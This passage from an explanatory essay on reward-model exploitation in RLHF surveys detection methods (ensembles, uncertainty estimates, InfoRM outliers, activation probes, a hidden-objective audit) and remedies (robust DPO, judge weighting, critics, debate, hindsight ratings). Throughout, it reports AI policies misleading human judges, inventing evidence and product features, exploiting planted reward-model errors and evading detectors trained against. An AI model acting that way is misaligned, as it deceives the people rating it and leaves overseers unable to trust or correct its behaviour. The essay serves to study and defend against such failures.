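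Ensembles drawn from different base models worked best. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, the largest such ensemble chose a summary that beat the original policy's 90% of the time. The figure was 87% for an ensemble built on one base model and 85% for a single reward model. (A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons did the scoring, so these figures may be too high.)

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for behaviours that no ensemble had stopped. A policy trained for helpfulness wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. A policy trained to summarise doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the source. A third, trained for factual consistency, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded each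 of these behaviours.

Members agree on such errors because they have learned from the same comparisons. If slightly longer summaries tended to win, each model may learn that longer is better and apply this to lengths that no judge has seen. Their disagreement is a fair measure of uncertainty about close decisions, but it can vanish far from the data because they all extrapolate the same way.

The same reasoning applies to the judge's errors. If people reliably prefer confident wrong answers, five well-trained reward models will all learn to score those answers highly, and the only model that scores them low might be one that learned people's preferences badly.

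### Cheaper measures of uncertainty

Running several large reward models takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one network three final layers, and a policy trained with it got about the same gold score as one trained with three full models. But the three layers share the rest of the network, so they may share more errors than separate models would. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later designs that split one reward model into specialised parts, which often takes more computation.

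Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. They take the activations e from its last layer and compute

uncertainty = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where the matrix M summarises the activations of all the answers in the training comparisons, and b is a constant. Suppose that answers have just two features, and the training data contain 100 answers with one feature and a single answer with the other. Ignoring a small correction, a new answer with the common feature has an uncertainty of 0.1 × b, and one with the rare feature has an uncertainty of b.

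This measure, unlike disagreement in an ensemble, grows with distance from the data, so it could detect some of the behaviours that Eisenstein and colleagues found. In tests where a larger reward model supplied the gold score, the measure rose as the gap between the learned reward and the gold score widened. Disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five models did not fix this.

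The formula measures only how unfamiliar an answer is, and a familiar answer can still be wrong. If hurried reviewers approved confident mistakes in a thousand comparisons, those comparisons would lower the uncertainty for the next confident mistake.

### Outliers in a compressed representation

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, also look for unusual answers, but they first change how the reward model represents them. Their reward model passes each answer through a small set of numbers called a *bottleneck*. Training favours information in the bottleneck that helps predict people's choices and penalises other information about the answer. They report that, in the bottleneck, exploited answers lie far from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning.

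The index groups the trained policy's answers into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest original answer. It then multiplies each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and adds up the results. If 90 answers form a cluster at distance 1 and 10 form another at distance 20, the index is 90 + 200 = 290, so a small group of answers far from the originals can dominate it. In one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

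*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, replaced the index with a standard test for outliers. The test flags an answer if one that far from the original answers would occur by chance less than, say, 1% of the time. The share of flagged answers measures how severe the exploitation is. The pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets.

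The evidence that the outliers are exploited answers rests on labels from GPT-4, which used a list of known symptoms that included excessive caution, straying from the request and meaningless repetition. These faults are easy to see. A fluent answer with one false figure has none of them, so the experiments don't show whether it would be an outlier.

A more basic problem with the claim that the bottleneck removes spurious features is that it removes only what doesn't help to predict people's choices. If judges favour a confident tone, tone helps to predict their choices, so the bottleneck will tend to keep it. InfoRM may therefore reduce the reward model's errors in predicting what judges prefer, but it can't detect mistakes in the judges' preferences themselves.

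An outlier can also be an improvement, because a policy that learned to solve problems it used to get wrong might write answers unlike any of its earlier ones. Miao and colleagues report that normal answers stayed close to the originals, but reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly changed how models conversed. A policy that gains a new skill would be a harder test. Their method also depends on the bottleneck, since they did not find the same pattern in ordinary reward models. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the index reacts with some delay and needs extra test runs.

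### When the detector joins the training

The 2025 study also penalises the policy for producing outliers. The variance penalty in ensembles and the method of Zhang and colleagues use uncertainty in a similar way. Training against a detector can improve the policy, but it makes the detector less useful afterwards. If training removes the answers that the detector flags, any exploited answers that remain will be ones it misses.

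Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty stayed stable when they trained against it but rose sharply in ordinary training. Stable uncertainty alone could mean that exploitation had stopped or that it had moved to familiar-looking answers. The gold score also stayed high, which showed that exploitation had stopped. A developer who trains on human preferences has no gold score, and would need to keep a separate detector that is not used in training or check a sample of answers by hand.

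### Probes on the policy

The methods so far inspect the reward model, but researchers can also inspect the policy, using a *probe*. The simplest probe is a direction in the policy's activations, found in much the same way as Fein and colleagues' direction for hedging. Researchers record the activations for examples with and without some property, such as deception, take the difference between the two sets, and measure how far a new output's activations lie along it.

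Probes can work very well on deliberately sabotaged models. One probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a *backdoored* model, which behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt makes it misbehave. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. When Wen and colleagues applied the probe to the policies from their human experiment, it did no better than chance.

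"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concluded that methods built to catch intended deception don't carry over to unintended deception. This is plausible, because training a model to deceive when a trigger is present teaches it to compute whether the trigger is there, and a probe can pick up the result. A policy that has learned a persuasive style doesn't need to compute anything similar, and may write right and wrong answers in exactly the same way.

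But the dispute over the training makes this failure hard to interpret. On most reading questions, the policy had received too little of the passage to determine the answer. If nothing in its input distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one, its activations can't reliably do so either, and any probe for wrong answers would fail. The failure would then be due to the missing text rather than a weakness of probes.

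The programming policy is a better subject for probing because truncation affected it less. The retrained reading policy, which had the full passages, would be better still. Researchers could train a new probe on answers whose correctness they had checked, then test it on other answers. If the probe succeeded, the policy's activations would contain information about its errors that human judges lacked, and the probe could help find the judges' errors. If it failed, the policy might be making errors without any internal sign of them.

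Even an excellent probe raises many false alarms when bad outputs are rare. If scores for good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 99.3% can catch about 87% of bad outputs while flagging 1% of good ones. If one output in 1,000 is bad, only about 8% of the outputs it flags would be bad.

### An audit with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find exploitation by combining several methods. They first trained a language model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began to exploit other errors described in the documents, which it had not been trained to exploit. This suggests it had learned a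 general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful features in its activations. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

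The result is encouraging for developers, who have the weights and the training data, but less so for outsiders. There were only four teams, so differences in skill could explain part of the outcome. The successful teams also had the training data, so the experiment can't show whether the activations alone would have been enough.

The planted objective was probably easier to find than ordinary exploitation would be, because the training data described the errors explicitly and the model had learned to connect its behaviour with what reward models score highly. The robot that put its hand in front of the camera was not trained on any documents about its judges, so an auditor would have found no such clue.

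## What reduces exploitation, and at what cost?

A developer who finds that a policy is exploiting its judges can train the policy less, correct the judges' labels, help the judges evaluate the work, ask for their verdicts later, or change how their answers count. These remedies address different causes. Correcting labels does not help a judge understand work she cannot follow. Even a good assistant is little help to a judge who rates a purchase before the product arrives.

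### Optimising less

The crudest remedy is to optimise less, by trying fewer candidates, stopping training early or raising the KL penalty that keeps a policy near its starting model. The developer doesn't need to know what the judges get wrong. In best-of-n sampling, this can also keep most of the gain. In the earlier example with Gao and colleagues' formula, the gold score peaks at about 1,400 candidates, but stopping at 12 gives three quarters of the maximum gain.

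Weaker selection reduces real gains along with exploited ones. If confident tone and quality contribute equally to the variation in scores, half of every gain comes from tone, whether the process tries ten candidates or ten thousand. A developer who halves the gain in score therefore also gives up half the real improvement. Weaker selection helps most when stronger selection would eventually lower quality, but only a gold audit can locate the point where the decline starts. That point may come early. In Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

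### Correcting for random slips

Random slips shrink the gaps between learned rewards, and the largest gaps shrink most. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a training loss that undoes this. Let L be the usual DPO loss for a comparison as the judge recorded it, L′ the loss if her label were reversed, and ε the share of labels that slips have flipped. Then

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′]/(1 − 2ε).

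To see why this works, let A be the loss with the correct label and B the loss with the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, so the top of the fraction averages

(1 − ε) × [(1 − ε)A − εB] + ε × [(1 − ε)B − εA] = (1 − 2ε)A.

The B terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves A, the loss that perfect labels would have given. In the earlier example with 20% flips, the robust loss restores the reward gap from 1.2 to 2.9, given enough data. A habit that slightly improves nine answers and ruins the tenth would then correctly lose reward.

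With a label flip rate of ε, the loss needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a small language model trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They trained on 10,000 comparisons and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. A more familiar correction, which adds a little of the reversed loss where robust DPO subtracts it, scored 0.83. In a dialogue test with a larger model and an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, and ordinary DPO improved it by 45.8%.

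The theory assumes that every label has the same chance, ε, of being flipped and that the developer knows ε. In practice, developers have to tune ε on held-out comparisons, which also contain mistakes.

The correction can also make a shared bias worse. If people choose one answer with frequency p, the robust loss fits a preference of (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the earlier example, 70% of judges relied on tone and chose a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one. With ε set to 20%, the formula treats most of the careful minority's votes as slips, so the fitted preference for the wrong answer rises from 70% to 83%, and its lead in reward from 0.85 to 1.6.

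### Weighting judges by reliability

If several people judge each pair, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is instead of assuming one flip rate for everybody. Huang and colleagues, who infer each judge's reliability from the votes themselves, also drop pairs that are probably ties and give the rest a weight based on agreement. If reliable judges favour one answer with a weighted share P, the raw weight is

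1 + P × log₂P + (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P).

For five equally reliable judges, this gives a weight of 1 to a 5–0 vote, 0.28 to a 4–1 vote and 0.03 to a 3–2 vote. Training directly on these weights worked no better than ordinary DPO, so the researchers compressed them to between 0.5 and 1. With their standard setting, a 3–2 vote counts 58% as much as a unanimous one.

The study trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, then compared its answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-corrected win rate was 35.6% with ordinary DPO and 38.3% with the full method. The rate was 37.5% without the agreement weights and 35.8% without the reliability estimates, so most of the gain came from the cleaner labels that the reliability estimates produced. With these estimates, 29% of pairs were classified as ties, compared with 12% under a plain vote. Dropping the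 pairs that annotators felt least sure about helped less, raising the win rate only to 36.1%.

This method has the same weakness as the robust loss, because both detect mistaken labels by their disagreement with other labels. A confident wrong answer that fools all five judges produces no disagreement, so it gets the largest weight. Correcting a shared bias requires information that the judges didn't have or didn't use.

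### Giving judges a critic

A second model can supply some of that information by pointing out faults in the first model's work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such a critic at OpenAI using planted errors (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

1. Contractors edited programs written by ChatGPT to add subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. They checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept out the easy ones.
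3. They then rated several critiques of the altered program. Knowing where the bug was made this much easier.
4. A reward model learned from the ratings, and the new critic, CriticGPT, trained against it.

The critic found many more planted bugs than contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the critic's review to a human one 63% of the time. Contractors who worked from the critic's draft wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone.

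The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique and agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison probably overstates how much critiques help the judges, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and persuasive critiques may have swayed some contractors.

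The critic also invented bugs, and versions that caught more real bugs tended to invent more. Contractors working with the critic removed some of the false claims, but their reviews still contained more of them than reviews by people alone. An invented bug can lead a judge to reject a correct program. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may replace some human biases with new, consistent ones, which a policy could learn to exploit. The assisted reviews were better, but they didn't train a policy on the assisted judgements, so their experiment doesn't show whether critics reduce exploitation.

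### Letting two models argue

In a *debate*, two models defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used questions about a text that only the debaters could read. They could quote the text to the judge, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. This prevents invented evidence, one of the main tactics of the reading policy in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It doesn't prevent that policy's other tactic, choosing genuine sentences that seem to support a wrong answer, so the judge relies on the opposing debater to supply the context.

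Stronger debaters helped the judges more. When judges heard only a single adviser, much as a judge in ordinary RLHF hears only one side, a stronger adviser helped them less, because they agreed with it more often even when it defended a wrong answer.

It is less clear that debate helps when the judge lacks expertise rather than access to a text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic airliners or "mirror life". Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others instead questioned a single adviser, who defended the right statement in some sessions and the wrong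 one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is less impressive because the debate group started below chance. The percentages suggest a group of 92, and 57.6% of 92 people is not clearly better than guessing. Adding participants who read a debate before discussing it in a group gives stronger evidence, since 61.3% of all these participants chose correctly after reading. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

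Using language models as judges would be cheaper, but debate helped them less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The help judges receive also has to improve as the policy does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games, in which debate did best among the methods compared, but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

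### When the helper is wrong

A helper can also mislead judges. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could question a chatbot before giving a final answer. They knew that the chatbot was usually right but not always. When it was asked the questions directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

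People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot. Anyone who had accepted all its original answers would have scored 75%. However, accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's value for training. Someone who accepts everything has a false positive rate of 100%, and her verdicts provide no training signal. Based on the reported counts, the participants ended up agreeing with about 82% of the chatbot's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, so their verdicts provide a weak signal.

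Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. These participants were more accurate than the others when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, but there was no clear benefit overall. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked at which parts of a helper's output mislead people. They built a fact-checking model and tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The model judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy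 to 89.3%.

They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the model's output for the sentences it found hard.

| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | No clear change (61.5% to 64.0%) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Accuracy rose to 86% | Accuracy fell |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

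Showing raters only the evidence was the one form of help that improved their ratings when the model was right without making them worse when it was wrong. A majority vote of raters with this help reached 91.3% overall accuracy. But in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice and did better unaided, the evidence no longer helped. Seeing the full output with a confidence score made their ratings worse.

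So the objection is partly right. Verdicts and polished reasoning do mislead people, and evidence they can check themselves is safer. But the fact-checker in this study had no incentive to choose misleading evidence. A helper trained to win the judges' approval would have that incentive, and could learn to select misleading quotations, as Wen and colleagues' policy did.

### Asking later

Some judges are misled only because they answer too soon. In *RLHS*, a chatbot learned to invent product features to please simulated customers. The paper proposes collecting ratings in hindsight. After each conversation, a language model simulates the customer buying a product, finding out whether it has the feature she needed, and only then rating the advice. In the user study, people who used the chatbot trained this way made better purchases and were more satisfied than those who used one trained on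 immediate ratings, even though all of its hindsight feedback was simulated.

An invented example shows why the delay matters. Suppose a chatbot doesn't know whether a television has 8K resolution. If it says the television does, the customer immediately rates the answer +1. If it admits that it doesn't know, she rates the answer 0.2. Suppose also that 60% of such televisions lack 8K, and that a customer who discovers this changes her rating to −1. The claim then earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, which is less than the 0.2 for admitting ignorance.

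Waiting for real consequences is slow, and many users never come back to report them. Simulating them is quick, but a policy can exploit errors in the simulation too. If the simulation overlooks more than a third of the missing features, the false claim earns more than 0.2 and training favours it again. Hindsight also works only for faults that come to light. A customer soon notices a missing feature, but someone a chatbot has talked out of apologising may never learn how the apology would have gone.

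### Letting judges say they cannot tell

In the obscurity model used earlier, judges accept 95% of clear, correct work, 20% of clear, incorrect work and 50% of work they cannot follow. The last figure is high because they have to guess. A developer could let them answer "cannot tell" and score that answer as a rejection. Suppose this cuts the acceptance rate for obscure work from 50% to 10%. Obscuring work would then always lower its chance of acceptance, because even clear, incorrect work is accepted 20% of the time. This holds even for a policy that can obscure its failures and leave its correct work clear.

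The drawback is that judges also reject correct work that is hard to check.

| Method | Correct | Approved when judges guess | Approved with "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Obscure | 90% | 50% | 10% |

When judges guess, training favours the obscure method, which in this case is the better one. Under the new rule, training favours the clear method, and the share of correct solutions falls from 90% to 30%. The rule therefore makes sense where undetected errors do serious harm and most good work can be made clear.

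Judges also have to be willing to answer "cannot tell". Jain and colleagues gave their raters a "Can't confidently assess" button, but asked them to try to avoid it and counted it as a mistake in the analysis. A developer who adopts this rule should count "cannot tell" against the work and never against the judge. Even then, the rule can't help when judges are fooled without feeling any doubt, like those who watched the robot hand.

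Real judges may be unsure about most of what they see. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that people gave with at least 85% confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. Rejecting all work that judges are unsure about would discard much good work. A developer could instead send those cases to a slower reviewer, who could still approve work that is correct but obscure. If judges answered "cannot tell" for a third of 1,000 programs, and each program took half an hour to check properly, this would add about 167 hours of work.
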